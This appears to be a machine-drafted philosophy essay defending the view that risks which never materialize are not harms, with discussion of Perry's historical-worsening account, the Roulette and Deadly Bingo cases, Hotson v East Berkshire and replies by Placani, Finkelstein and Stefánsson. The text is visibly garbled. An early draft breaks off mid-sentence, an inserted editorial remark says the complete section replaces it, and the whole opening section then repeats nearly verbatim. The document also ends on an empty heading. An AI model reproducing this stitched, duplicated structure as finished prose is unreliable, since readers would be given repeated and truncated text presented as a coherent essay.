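# Does a Risk That Never Materializes Count Morally? The Case for Counting Only Actual Harm

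## What the view claims and the terms it uses

The ethics of risk is the study of when one person may expose another to a chance of harm, and what she owes him if she does. Much of the literature deals with pure risks. A pure risk is one that a person imposes on someone who is unaware of it, and that does not result in the harm it threatens. Rowe gives an everyday example in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the sidewalk, who never notices her. Some philosophers and legal theorists hold that such a risk harms nobody. Some of them add that it wrongs nobody, or that risk matters only as a predictor of the harms that do occur. Many of the arguments come from theorists of tort law, under which people sue one another for injuries and losses, because a claimant normally has to show that she has suffered an injury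 or loss.

The case known as Roulette isolates the question. Shooter enters the room of her sleeping housemate, Target, aims a revolver at her with one of its six chambers loaded, and pulls the trigger once. No bullet fires. Shooter never does this again and never tells anyone, and Target wakes up and goes about her day. Almost everyone thinks Shooter did something terrible, but it is much less clear what, if anything, happened to Target.

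Suppose instead that Shooter confesses at breakfast. Target might take fright, buy a lock, sleep at friends' houses for a month or move out altogether. These are materialized harms, so someone who counts only actual harm counts them all. They make the risk "impure", a term that goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1986). Both sides therefore count much of what is bad about living with danger, such as worry and the expense of precautions, and disagree only about what, if anything, is bad about a risk that has no such effects.

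Three claims about what remains need separating:

1. The no-harm thesis: exposure to a pure risk does not make anyone worse off.
2. The no-wrong thesis: imposing a pure risk violates no right or duty owed to the person exposed.
3. The predictor thesis: risk matters morally only as evidence of harms that will actually occur.

In Roulette, the no-harm thesis implies that Shooter's visit left Target no worse off, and the no-wrong thesis implies that Shooter violated none of Target's rights. On the predictor thesis, the one-in-six chance was a reason to stop Shooter only because it was evidence of a death, and no death occurred.

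### Harm

Most participants in the debate about risk start from Joel Feinberg's work. Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, defined a harm as a setback to an interest, and an interest as something in which a person has a stake. A thief who takes your wallet sets back your interest in your property. Feinberg distinguished welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, are things people need whatever their plans are. Ulterior interests are the plans themselves, such as a career or political power. The debate mostly concerns welfare interests.

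Feinberg built more than this into the statement that one person harms another. The conduct must also be faulty, lack any excuse or justification, and violate a right of the victim's. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, strips those conditions out. Suppose that someone innocently directs a beauty contestant to Atlantic City when the pageant is in Houston that year, and she misses it. He was not at fault and he violated no right of hers, but on Perry's account he harmed her. I follow that usage here would beg

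(The draft above broke off mid-sentence. The complete section follows and replaces it.)

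## What the view claims and the terms it uses

The ethics of risk concerns when one person may expose another to a chance of harm, and what she owes him if she does. Much of the literature deals with pure risks, which one person imposes on another without the other's knowledge and which do not result in the harm they threaten. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Rowe gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the sidewalk who never notices her. Some philosophers and legal theorists hold that such a risk harms nobody. Some of them add that it wrongs nobody, or that risk matters only as a predictor of actual harm. Many of the arguments come from theorists of tort law, under which people sue one another for injuries and losses, because a claimant normally has to show that she has suffered an injury or loss.

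The case known as Roulette isolates the question. Shooter comes into the room where her housemate, Target, is sleeping, points a revolver at her, and pulls the trigger once. One of the revolver's six chambers is loaded, but no bullet fires. Shooter never does it again and never tells anyone, and Target wakes up and goes about her day. Almost everyone thinks Shooter did something terrible, but it is much less clear what, if anything, happened to Target.

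Suppose instead that Shooter confesses at breakfast. Target might become frightened, buy a lock, sleep at friends' houses for a month or move out. These are materialized harms, so someone who counts only actual harm counts all of them. They make the risk impure, in terminology that goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1986). Both sides therefore agree that much of what is bad about living with danger, such as worry and the expense of precautions, counts morally, and the dispute is over whether a risk that causes no such harm counts too.

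Three separate claims are in play:

1. The no-harm thesis: exposure to a pure risk does not make anyone worse off.
2. The no-wrong thesis: imposing a pure risk violates no right or duty owed to the person exposed.
3. The predictor thesis: risk matters morally only as evidence of harms that will actually occur.

In Roulette, the no-harm thesis implies that Shooter's visit left Target no worse off, and the no-wrong thesis implies that Shooter violated none of her rights. On the predictor thesis, the one-in-six chance was a reason to stop Shooter only because it was evidence that Target would die, and she survived.

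### Harm

Most participants in the debate about risk start from the work of Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law. He defined a harm as a setback to an interest, and an interest as something in which a person has a stake. A thief who takes your wallet sets back your interest in your property. Feinberg distinguished welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, are things people need whatever their plans are. Ulterior interests are the plans themselves, such as pursuing a career or political power. The debate mostly concerns welfare interests.

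Feinberg holds that one person harms another only if the conduct is also faulty, has no excuse or justification, and violates one of the victim's rights. Perry (2003) drops these conditions in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. If someone innocently directs a beauty contestant to Atlantic City when the pageant is in Houston that year, and she misses it, then on Perry's account he harmed her, even though he was not at fault and violated none of her rights. Perry's usage is better here because under Feinberg's full definition we could not ask whether Target suffered harm without first asking whether Shooter wronged her.

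Judging whether something is a setback requires a baseline for comparison, and there are two main candidates. On the counterfactual test, an event harms a person if she is worse off than she would have been without it. For example, a burglar alarm that fails to wake you harms nobody if there was no burglar. On the historical worsening test, an event harms a person if it leaves an interest of hers in a worse state than before, as when a fall breaks her leg.

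The tests can give different results. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires with separate origins joined and burned down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone. The person who set one of them left the owner worse off than before, but no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Feinberg, who favoured the counterfactual test, gave the reverse example, in which a kidnapper detains a contestant who would have won a million dollars. He argued that she has as much money as before but is worse off than she would have been. Perry, who favours the historical test, replies that she did lose something she had, the option of competing.

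The two tests seem to agree in Roulette. Target wakes in the same state in which she fell asleep, and she would have woken in that state if Shooter had stayed in the kitchen. Choosing between the tests therefore does little to settle the matter. To settle it, we would have to decide which interests count, and in particular whether Target has an interest in safety, respectful treatment or open options that Shooter can set back without affecting her body or mind.

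### Wronging, duty and probability

To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that particular person. If I break a promise to you, I wrong you and not your neighbour. Acting wrongly is broader, because some duties may be owed to nobody in particular. For example, a person who destroys a remote and beautiful landscape may act wrongly even though no one has a claim against her. Culpability is blameworthiness for what an agent believed, intended or disregarded, whatever the result, so an assassin whose rifle jams is still highly culpable.

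A duty can be fact-relative, meaning that it depends on all the facts, or evidence-relative, meaning that it depends on the available evidence. If someone turns on her stove and, because of a wiring fault that nobody could have detected, electrocutes the man next door, she breaches a fact-relative duty but not an evidence-relative one. The reverse is true in roulette when the chamber under the hammer is empty. Pulling the trigger breaches an evidence-relative duty, because on the evidence there was a one in six chance that it would kill, but it breaches no fact-relative duty, because it was not going to injure anyone.

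That figure can also be read in two ways. An epistemic probability measures what someone knows or believes, like a forecaster's 60 per cent confidence in rain. An objective probability is a feature of the world, such as how often a fair coin lands tails over a very long run of tosses. Rowe gives a case in which the two differ. Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, intending to kill him. She believes she has loaded one live round, but the round is a blank. The epistemic probability for Beth that the shot will kill Adam is about 0.167, while the objective probability is zero. Whether she imposed a risk on Adam depends on whether risk is epistemic or objective probability, and an argument that works for one kind may fail for the other.

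### How the three claims are related

The no-harm thesis does not entail the no-wrong thesis without a further premise, that only what harms a person can wrong her. Perry accepts the no-harm thesis but offers a counterexample to this premise. A promises B to turn a pirouette at a certain time and place, and then does not bother. B has not relied on the promise and never finds out. A violated B's right to the pirouette, yet it is hard to point to anything in B's life that went worse. Perry also allows that a trespass can be harmless, since the right to keep others off one's land serves further interests, such as privacy, which a given trespass may not affect.

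A defender of the premise can borrow a reply from Feinberg. Placani (2017) reports in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that Feinberg thought nearly all wrongs are to some extent harms. Even a broken promise that happens to leave the promisee better off sets back her interest in being able to determine the future for herself. On that view B was harmed, so the pirouette is not a counterexample.

But if, as the reply holds, violating a right is enough to set back an interest, then nobody can know that Target escaped harm until they know that Shooter violated no right of hers. The no-wrong thesis would have to be established first, so the no-harm thesis could not support it. The premise looks false if harm is understood narrowly enough to make the no-harm thesis plausible, and broadening the notion of harm to save the premise puts that thesis in doubt.

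The no-wrong thesis also does not entail the no-harm thesis, because people can be harmed without being wronged. A rescuer who has to break a drowning man's arm to get him out of the water harms him but is fully justified in doing so.

The step from the no-wrong thesis to the predictor thesis needs the additional premise that risk could matter in its own right only by harming or wronging the person exposed to it. Someone might deny this and hold that Shooter breached a duty owed to no one in particular. Person-affecting views, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, would rule out part of this reply. Someone who accepts the predictor thesis can still blame Shooter for ignoring strong evidence that Target would die, so her culpability is less of a problem for the thesis than it may seem.

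The inference is much easier in the opposite direction. If harms and wrongs matter morally, and pure risk does not matter in its own right, then pure risk is neither a harm nor a wrong. The predictor thesis is therefore the strongest of the three and the most open to refutation. A successful argument that Shooter wronged Target would refute both the predictor thesis and the no-wrong thesis, but not the no-harm thesis.

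### Who holds what

The most common position among critics of risk-as-harm is that a risk is not itself a harm but that imposing it can still wrong someone. Perry argues that exposure to risk is not in itself a harm, because of what probabilities are and which interests are basic, but holds that people can have a right against it. Rowe also denies that a risk of harm can itself be a harm, but accepts that Beth plausibly wrongs Adam by driving drunk. According to Placani, the legal theorist Heidi Hurd goes further and argues that risks cannot be wrongs, because to risk is already to risk a wrong, and so calling the risk itself a wrong would be circular.

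Other writers hold that a pure risk can harm, though they appeal to different interests. Claire Finkelstein argues in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that people prefer not to run unwanted risks, so whoever imposes one thwarts that preference and lowers their welfare. John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk reduces a person's autonomy, much as a trap on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even for someone who never takes the path. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that for Oberdiek the loss is to the victim's "normative life" and may not affect her experience or her body. The reviewer finds his account of how risk reduces autonomy inadequate.

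Placani appeals to dignity, and her claim is the most limited of the three. She defends it for risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent and with the aim of doing harm. She argues that such targeting sets back a person's interest in respect, whether or not the harm occurs. Shooter may not fit this description, since she could be playing for the thrill and hoping for an empty chamber. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but does not work out which ones do.

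Zhou (2024) writes in *Undesirably risky affairs* that the dominant view denies that risk is a harm. But Zhou defends the minority position, in a version close to Finkelstein's, that being exposed to unwanted risks can harm people.

### Why the answer matters

The most practical issue at stake is compensation. Under the damage requirement, a negligence claim fails unless the claimant has suffered actual loss or injury. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, observe that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, and they quote Finkelstein herself: "In tort, there can be no damages if no one has been harmed". If exposure to risk is a harm, then Adam has suffered one, and many people who do not now sue might also have a claim. If it is not, lawyers who want to compensate him have to give up the damage requirement. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death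 and Harm* that imposing a risk, where risk means a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability presupposes harm.

The strength of rights is harder to explain without appeal to harm. Many theorists hold that, other things equal, the harm that violating a right would do determines how stringent the right is, which is why the right against torture outweighs the right against a slap. Target's right against Shooter, if she has one, seems very stringent. But if the round of roulette did her no harm, this measure gives her right no weight. Anyone who accepts the no-harm thesis but rejects the no-wrong thesis therefore needs another measure. An obvious candidate is the size and likelihood of the harm that Shooter threatened.

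Defensive force raises a similar difficulty. Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, holds that a potential victim or a bystander may use even extreme force to prevent a risk of this kind, and then asks what right the risk could infringe if it does no harm. On most accounts, force is permissible only in proportion to the harm it averts, and a friend who tackles Shooter in the doorway when the chamber is in fact empty averts no harm. His evidence still gave Target a one-in-six chance of dying, and that may well be enough to justify him. But it does not yet explain why Shooter may not fight back. The natural explanation is that she was about to violate Target's right, but anyone who holds the no-wrong thesis must reject it.

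## Perry's argument that a risk is not a harm

Stephen Perry worked out the best-known argument for the no-harm thesis in three pieces. In a 1995 chapter, "Risk, Harm, and Responsibility", he argued that exposing someone to a risk cannot in itself harm her, because of what Perry later called "the peculiar epistemic character of risk". His 2003 article sets out his account of harm and narrows the earlier conclusion, so that it concerns only a person's most basic interests. "Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights", a 2007 chapter in a volume that Tim Lewens edited, takes on the view that risks harm people by thwarting their preferences. Put together, the argument runs:

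1. An event harms a person only if it causes one of her core interests, such as life or health, to become worse than it was.
2. Leaving aside effects such as fright or indignity, a pure risk could do this in only two ways. Either a higher probability of injury is itself a worse condition to be in, or freedom from risk is a core interest of its own.
3. Where the facts already settle whether the injury will occur, its probability measures someone's ignorance or the rate of injury in some group. Neither is part of the exposed person's condition.
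4. Freedom from risk is not a core interest, and people's preference for it does not make it one.
5. So where the facts already settle the outcome, exposure to a pure risk does not in itself harm anyone.

The conclusion leaves open whether imposing the risk violates a right, which Perry thinks it can.

### Harm as a change for the worse

Perry adds a requirement to the historical test: a causal process must bring about the setback. The process need not involve a human being, since hurricanes also harm people. He presents the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition of harm, because some setbacks may be to interests of the wrong kind.

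Perry begins his case for his account of harm with examples in which the counterfactual test seems to give the wrong answer. In the best known, a taxi driver on the way to the airport negligently hits another car, and his passenger breaks a leg and misses the flight. The plane crashes soon after take-off and everyone aboard dies. If the driver had been careful, the passenger would be dead, so on the counterfactual test the collision did not harm him. Feinberg defended the test by applying it to the period before the plane crashed, when the passenger was still worse off than he would have been. Perry replies that nothing in the test justifies limiting it to that period, and that even in the ambulance the passenger is better off than he would have been on his way to the departure gate. Perry also rejects Feinberg's idea that all of a person's interests add up to a single total, in which a saved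 life could cancel out a broken leg. On Perry's account, we only have to compare the leg before and after the collision.

Perry gets a similar result by changing the timing in *Kingston*, the case of the two fires. Suppose the first fire burns down the house and, by using up the fuel in between, stops a second fire that would have arrived at exactly the same moment. The owner is then never worse off, even briefly, than he would have been without the first fire. Perry thinks it is still obvious that the first fire harmed him. He treats whether the person who set it should pay as a separate question, and he thinks what would have happened anyway does matter to that question.

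The historical test does not by itself show that Target was unharmed in Roulette, even though she is as healthy in the morning as she was the night before. A broken leg is a harm even if it heals fully in six weeks. Someone who thinks that risk is a harm can likewise say that Target's condition got worse when Shooter aimed the gun at her and recovered when the hammer clicked on an empty chamber. To rule this out, Perry also has to show that a one-in-six probability of death is not a bad condition for a person to be in, even briefly, and that is the purpose of the third premise.

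### The argument from knowledge

Suppose Shooter spins the cylinder and it stops with an empty chamber next in line. This pull of the trigger now cannot kill anyone. Shooter does not know that, and on her evidence the probability that Target will die is one in six. A second housemate, who can see into the cylinder, puts the probability at zero. Both have judged their evidence correctly. If the probability were a feature of Target's condition, as her temperature is, at least one of them would have to be wrong. Since neither is, the two figures must describe what each observer knows, which the second housemate can change by looking into the cylinder without affecting Target.

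Lex Loci (2013), a student law journal, summarises Perry's argument in these terms. Risk is a way of bridging a gap in our information, and in a deterministic universe anyone with full information could tell from the outset whether the harm was going to occur. (Later writers make a related point with an imagined perfect predictor.)

One objection is that people can be in a more or less dangerous condition. A man who has lost a kidney runs a greater risk of kidney failure than he did before, and he is worse off even if the other kidney lasts until he dies at ninety. But Perry can accept this, because the man has lost an organ, and we could describe that change without mentioning probability. Many real risks also involve bodily damage, such as a weakened heart or a damaged lung. They are not counterexamples to the no-harm thesis, because the harm has already occurred. In Roulette nothing about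 Target's body has changed, so if she was in a worse condition, only the probability made it worse.

### The reference-class problem

A more serious objection is that the one-in-six chance is an objective frequency. Revolvers loaded and spun this way fire about one time in six, whatever anyone believes about them.

The difficulty is that a frequency belongs to a group of cases, known as a reference class, and each case belongs to many such groups. Suppose that 5 per cent of fifty-year-old men have a heart attack within ten years, but the rate is 12 per cent among those who smoke and 3 per cent among those who run every day. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs every day belongs to all three groups. All three rates are correct, but it is unclear which one is his risk.

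Narrowing the class does not reveal the man's true level of risk if the facts settle who will have a heart attack. We should use data on smokers who run if they are available, and then adjust for his blood pressure and family history. But the narrowest class contains only men who are like him in every respect that bears on heart attacks, and those men will all have one or all escape. The rate in that class is therefore either 0 or 100 per cent, which is a statement of what will happen to him rather than a level of risk. Any figure in between depends on which facts about him we have left out. The same is true of the revolver. It belongs to the class of revolvers with one loaded chamber, which fire one time in six, and also to the class of revolvers with an empty chamber next in line, which never fire.

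A defender of frequencies can rightly reply that the rate in a wide class is still a fact about the world, but it is a fact about the class. If a campaign persuaded half of the other fifty-year-old smokers to take a drug that protects their hearts, the rate of heart attacks among fifty-year-old smokers would fall, though nothing in our man's arteries would have changed. It is hard to believe that his life would go better as a result. The third premise allows that the rate is still very good evidence about him if we know little else, and that an insurer would be foolish to ignore it.

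### If the outcome is open

The third premise applies only where the facts already settle the outcome, and they may not always do so. Suppose that Shooter connects her gun to a speck of radioactive material, so that it fires only if a particular atom decays within the next minute, and that the laws of physics leave open whether it will. Nobody could then learn the outcome in advance by inspecting the gun, as they could by looking into the cylinder. The probability of decay would describe the apparatus, and it would be the same for an observer who knew everything there was to know. Anyone who makes the argument from knowledge has to concede that, in this case, things really could have gone either way for Target during that minute.

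This concession does not make the risk a harm, because we would still need a reason to think that a chance of death that never materializes sets back one of Target's interests. But Perry could no longer reply that the chance was only a measure of ignorance. He would have to rely on the claim that freedom from risk is not a core interest.

How much this matters depends on how many risks are like the radioactive gun. The argument requires only that the facts have settled the particular outcome by the time of the exposure, as they have when a revolver's cylinder has stopped. It does not require the whole universe to be deterministic. Risks that depend on what people will do next are harder cases. Whether a drunk driver hits a pedestrian may depend on whether the pedestrian decides to cross the road, and some philosophers hold that nothing settles such decisions in advance. If they are right,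 the argument does not cover many everyday risks.

### Hotson's hip

The leading legal test is *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A thirteen-year-old boy fell from a tree and injured his hip. The hospital missed the injury and sent him home, and doctors diagnosed it only when he came back five days later. The joint had lost its blood supply, which left him with a permanent disability. The trial judge found it 75 per cent likely that the fall had already ruptured too many blood vessels for any treatment to work. He treated the remaining 25 per cent as a chance of recovery that the hospital had taken away, and awarded the boy a quarter of full damages, or £11,500 out of £46,000. The House of Lords reversed the award. It treated the state of the boy's hip on arrival as a question of past fact, and held that, on the balance of probabilities, the fall had already made the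 disability unavoidable.

The boy knew about the danger and ended up disabled, so this is not a case of pure risk. It still bears on Perry's argument because the claim was that the lost chance was an injury separate from the disability.

Suppose a hundred boys have the same injury and the same delay in treatment. In seventy-five of them, the fall has destroyed so many blood vessels that nothing can save the joint. In the other twenty-five, enough vessels survive for prompt treatment to work. Gentry (2022), writing about probability in medical malpractice, calls these the "inevitable" and the "avoidable" class. The delay causes the boys in the inevitable class only five days of pain, but each boy in the avoidable class loses a working hip. The 25 per cent is the probability that a boy belongs to the avoidable class when we know only his injury, not a fraction of a hip that each boy loses.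 A good enough picture of his blood vessels on arrival would have replaced that figure with 0 or 100.

Gentry's own proposal for the courts seems to assume that there is already a fact about which class a patient was in. According to a Jotwell review, she wants courts to begin by adjusting the odds to the individual patient. They should then ask whether later evidence, such as an unusually fast-growing or slow-growing tumour, can show the patient's class. It would be odd to look for such evidence if there were no fact to find.

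Someone could agree with Perry that a lost chance is not a harm and still prefer the trial judge's method, because it charges the hospital the right total. A hundred awards of £11,500 come to £1.15 million, which is exactly what the delay cost the twenty-five boys at £46,000 each. The method does pay seventy-five boys for a loss they did not suffer, and it leaves each of the others £34,500 short. But the Lords' rule gives all hundred nothing for the disability, so a hospital that made this mistake every time would never pay for the disabilities it caused.

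Simons (2023) similarly defends partial damages in this special class of cases as an exception to the usual standard of proof. He warns that redefining the injury could support liability whenever a negligent person exposes others to harm, even if none results. David McCarthy has instead proposed a theory that makes people liable for imposing risk without first deciding whether the risk was a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta argue in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that Perry's objections to risk-based liability do not defeat McCarthy's theory.

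The twenty-five boys in the avoidable class are harder for Perry to account for than the seventy-five. Their hips were already injured when they arrived, and the hospital wrongly left them untreated. Perry holds that a pure omission cannot cause anything, and that a doctor who improves her patient's condition less than she should have has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him. He tentatively allows that blocking a body's natural tendency to heal is a harm, but these hips would not have healed by themselves. His best answer is probably that the families relied on the hospital. He accepts that failing in a duty can harm someone who relied on its performance to her detriment, and a family sent home by one hospital has no reason to try another. This argument covers the twenty-five only if their parents would otherwise have sought help elsewhere.

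Perry counts the kidnapped contestant's lost option of competing as a harm, so one could also argue that the hospital harmed all hundred boys, since each lost the option of prompt treatment. But Perry has valuable options in mind. A contestant who was certain to lose might still have got something out of competing. If a boy's joint was past saving, prompt treatment could offer him little except relief from pain, and he could already claim for the pain.

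### Preferences about risk

Much of this discussion does not bear on Finkelstein's argument that unwanted risks lower people's welfare by thwarting their preferences. Shooter thwarts Target's preference not to be put at risk even though Target never finds out. It does not matter whether the one-in-six chance is a fact about the gun or about Shooter's evidence, because people can have preferences about either.

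In a 2007 chapter, Perry challenges her to say which preferences count. If they are the ones people actually have, whether a risk harms someone would depend on that person's tastes, since people can prefer almost anything and some prefer danger. Actual preferences are also a poor guide to welfare when they rest on mistakes, as when a man wants to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains poison.

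The usual remedy is to count only the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. But if Target knew all the facts, she would know whether the gun was going to fire. If it was, she would object to being shot, which is an ordinary harm, and if it was not, she would have no risk to object to. John Oberdiek raises much the same objection to Finkelstein. Placani agrees with Finkelstein that some risks are harms, but finds Oberdiek's objections strong enough that she looks for a different basis for that view.

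A defender of Finkelstein can accept the first half of the dilemma. On any theory that ties welfare to preferences, what is bad for one person may not be bad for another, and people who hold such theories usually see this as an advantage. The theory would imply that Shooter does not harm a housemate who is indifferent to the danger, which is odd but not absurd. The poison is also less of a problem than it looks, because drinking it satisfies one of the man's preferences but frustrates many stronger ones, so the defender can still say that the drink is bad for him overall.

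A person can be fully informed before an event without knowing how it will turn out. Target could know how many chambers the gun has, how many are loaded, how freely the cylinder spins, and that nobody stands to gain anything from the game. She would then know that she had a one-in-six chance of dying, and she would surely prefer not to face that risk. If informed preferences are the ones people would have at this point, then full information does not eliminate risk.

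This is a good reply, but it depends on a distinction between the facts Target is allowed to know beforehand and the facts that reveal the result. In a deterministic world, nature provides no such distinction, because complete knowledge of the cylinder, the spring and the force of Shooter's thumb would let Target work out which chamber will come up. To preserve the risk, the defender has to give Target some of these facts and withhold others, perhaps by limiting her to what a reasonable person could find out.

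That limit is sensible, but it brings back the reference-class problem. If we tell her only how the gun is loaded, her chance of dying is one in six. If we also tell her where the cylinder stopped, it is zero. Her informed preferences would differ in the two cases, so on this theory whether Shooter harmed her would depend on how much we chose to tell her. This problem does not arise if the outcome is open, because even someone who knew every fact would not know whether the gun was going to fire.

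### Core and second-order interests

The fourth premise also has a basis independent of determinism and preferences. Perry grants that people have an interest in not being put at risk. If I have an interest in your not injuring me, I surely also have an interest in your not trying to injure me and in your not doing things that might injure me. But he regards these as second-order interests, which exist only because of the interest in not being injured. We protect them because doing so usually helps to prevent injuries. Placani quotes a later list of core interests from Perry's work, which includes life, health, dignity, bodily integrity, autonomy, freedom from severe pain and distress, and certain interests in property, but not freedom from risk.

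Perry admits that he relies partly on a strong intuition in denying that setbacks to second-order interests are harms. He also observes that these interests lead to further ones. If I have an interest in your not driving drunk near me, I presumably also have an interest in your not buying a bottle of whisky before you drive. The further we go, the less plausible it is that you harm me by acting against such an interest, and Perry thinks the boundary between core interests and the rest is a natural place to stop. This shows at most that we have to stop somewhere, and someone who thinks that risk is a harm could stop one step later.

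Perry's stronger point is that an opponent still needs a moral argument for putting this derived interest on a par with life and health. Saying that risking sets back an interest and that harms are setbacks to interests is not enough, because on his view not every setback is a harm.

Placani's appeal to dignity is an argument of this kind, and dignity is on Perry's own list. She also accuses him of assuming his conclusion. When Perry asks whether risking is harming, he stipulates that the risk sets back no core interest such as dignity. Placani points out that if harms are setbacks to core interests, it follows trivially that the risk is not a harm.

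Her complaint is fair if Perry meant to show that no one exposed to a pure risk is ever harmed in the process. But it is legitimate to use the stipulation to separate the risk from whatever comes with it. Perry wants to know whether the risk alone is a harm, and he accepts that deliberate indignity inflicted by another person is one.

Risk and indignity can occur separately. A camper asleep under a rotten branch is in danger, but nobody has shown her any disrespect. If Beth aims at Adam, meaning to kill him, and the only round in her gun is a blank, the objective probability of his death is zero, yet she treats him with as much contempt as if the round were live. Placani's argument would not cover this case, because she restricts it to agents who really do make harm more likely. But the case suggests that the contempt causes the harm in her examples too, and that the fourth premise survives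 her objection. Still, if people can suffer an indignity in their sleep, Perry would have to accept that a Shooter who was trying to kill Target harmed her by treating her as something to shoot at, though not by exposing her to a risk.

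## Later arguments that risk leaves its bearer no worse off

Someone who believes in risk harm, Finkelstein's name for the supposed harm of being exposed to a risk, could respond to Perry's argument in two ways. They could find a kind of probability that is more than a measure of ignorance or a fact about a group, or they could find an interest that a risk can set back even when nobody gets hurt. Rowe argues that neither subjective nor objective probability can establish risk harm, and Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that the interests philosophers have proposed can't establish it either.

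### The interference objection

Rowe objects that a risk, in itself, cannot interfere with a person's interests and so cannot set them back. He begins with subjective risk and the case in which Beth's only round is, unknown to her, a blank. The one-in-six chance that she will kill Adam is only her credence, or degree of belief. If that credence is the risk, the risk exists only in Beth's mind and does nothing to Adam, who is enjoying the weather on a park bench. He would have been unharmed even if the gun had gone off. *What's Wrong with Risk?* (Parr and Slavny 2019) makes the same point about many pure risks, although it asks when such risks are wrong, not whether they are harms.

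This claim is too strong if it covers every interest. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), a reply to Rowe, points out that Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth's love for him, which exists only in her mind. Rowe himself mentions deception and betrayal as things that can happen to a man outside his own body and mind. So whether a credence can set back an interest depends on which interest it is.

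The objection works well against Oberdiek, for whom the interest at stake is having enough safe options. If Beth wrongly believes that she has left a working trap on a path, Adam can still walk there safely, because her belief would do nothing to him. Oberdiek measures risk by what a reasonable person would believe on the evidence, not by what Beth believes, but a reasonable person can also be wrong, as Beth reasonably was about the blank.

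### Deadly Bingo

Finkelstein thinks a risk has to be objective to set back anyone's welfare, so Rowe needs a second argument to answer her. In his Deadly Bingo case, Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls. The gun points at Adam, who again knows nothing about it, and fires as soon as ball 13 comes out. The chance is now a feature of the machine rather than of Beth's beliefs.

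Rowe asks when this risk begins to harm Adam, if it does. The harm would have to begin when Beth presses the start button and the balls begin to tumble. Adam is in no danger when she builds the machine, only once she switches it on, and by the time a ball comes out, the lottery is over and no risk is left.

So far this argument does little to weaken the view that risk is itself a harm. A defender of that view can accept the last answer and say that the risk harms Adam for as long as the balls are tumbling. Philosophers have argued since Epicurus about when death harms the person who dies, yet most think that death does harm that person.

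To rule out the last answer, Rowe imagines a perfect predictor, who knows all the antecedent causes and can tell which ball will come out. Suppose she foresees that it will be number 7. Adam has a guardian who looks after his interests and knows about the prediction, though Adam does not. Rowe thinks that a rational guardian would pay nothing to remove the risk, just as she would pay nothing to stop someone from firing a gun that she knew was empty. His argument can be set out as follows:

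1. If an objective risk is itself a harm to Adam, then, other things being equal, it would be rational for his guardian to pay something to remove it.
2. A rational guardian who knew that number 13 was not going to come out would pay nothing.
3. The prediction does not change anything in the machine, so Adam still faces the same objective risk.
4. So the objective risk is not itself a harm to him.

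Someone might reply that the risk is harmful because real guardians cannot see the future. Rowe answers that the harm would then depend on what people know, which takes us back to subjective risk. He adds that people would find it hard to act on a theory that counts objective risks as harms, since they seldom know what objective risks they impose.

### Stefánsson's reply

Stefánsson rejects the third premise. Rowe treats objective risk as a relative frequency, as his opponents do in some form, and like them he assumes that objective chances can exist in a deterministic world. On that view, the chance that number 13 will come out is one in twenty whatever the predictor foresees. Stefánsson instead adopts an account by the philosopher Richard Bradley, on which the objective probability of an event is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have in it if she were as well informed as possible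 about the relevant facts.

If the predictor can be certain that number 13 will not come out, so can the ideal reasoner, and the objective probability that the gun will shoot Adam is zero. His guardian then keeps her money because there is no risk to remove, so her refusal to pay cannot show that a real risk would leave him unharmed. If nobody could make the prediction, Adam may be in real danger, but Rowe has given no reason to think that the guardian would still refuse.

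Stefánsson can also use this account to answer the interference objection. The ideal reasoner does not have to exist, so this kind of risk does not have to be in anyone's mind. He compares it to temperature, which depends entirely on facts about the world. A hot day can make it unsafe for Beth to go running, and he thinks a high enough probability of a heart attack can likewise set back her interest in safety, even if she is unaware of it.

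His main example of a pure risk is a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under stress. She never experiences enough stress for it to affect her, and she never finds out about it. She seems worse off than someone with a healthy heart, but the bodily defect is enough to explain why, as with the man who lost a kidney.

Stefánsson concedes that Rowe's objections work well in a deterministic world against risks understood as credences or frequencies. But he believes that on his own account pure risks can be harmful whether or not the world is deterministic, and this is hard to accept. In a deterministic world, a reasoner who knew the laws of nature and the exact position and speed of every ball would know which one would come out. Any risk that came to nothing would have had a probability of zero all along, so there would be no pure risks, though Stefánsson could still say that they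 would be harmful if they existed.

He might argue that no instrument could ever measure the balls precisely enough to predict the draw, so even the best-informed reasoner would have to put the chance at one in twenty. But if the causes had already determined that number 7 would come out, this figure would still be a measure of ignorance, even if nobody could remedy it, and Perry's argument from knowledge would apply. The comparison with temperature would also fail, because heat harms a runner through its effect on her body, regardless of what anyone can find out about the weather.

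Stefánsson's case is stronger if the outcome is open. If nothing yet settles which ball will come out, nobody can predict the result perfectly, and he is right that the predictor argument may make little sense. Adam's guardian would certainly pay to have the machine switched off, but the chance that it will kill him is reason enough. If she would pay £2 million to save him from certain death, she might pay £100,000 to remove a one-in-twenty chance of it, without adding anything for the exposure itself. A cautious guardian might pay more, but only to be surer of keeping him alive. Her willingness to pay is therefore no evidence that the risk would harm him if he survived.

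Rowe's predictor argument depends on the facts having settled the outcome, but the no-harm thesis can also be held about open outcomes. Anyone who holds it about those has to show that a chance of injury that never materializes sets back no interest of the person exposed to it.

### Wanting safety only as a means

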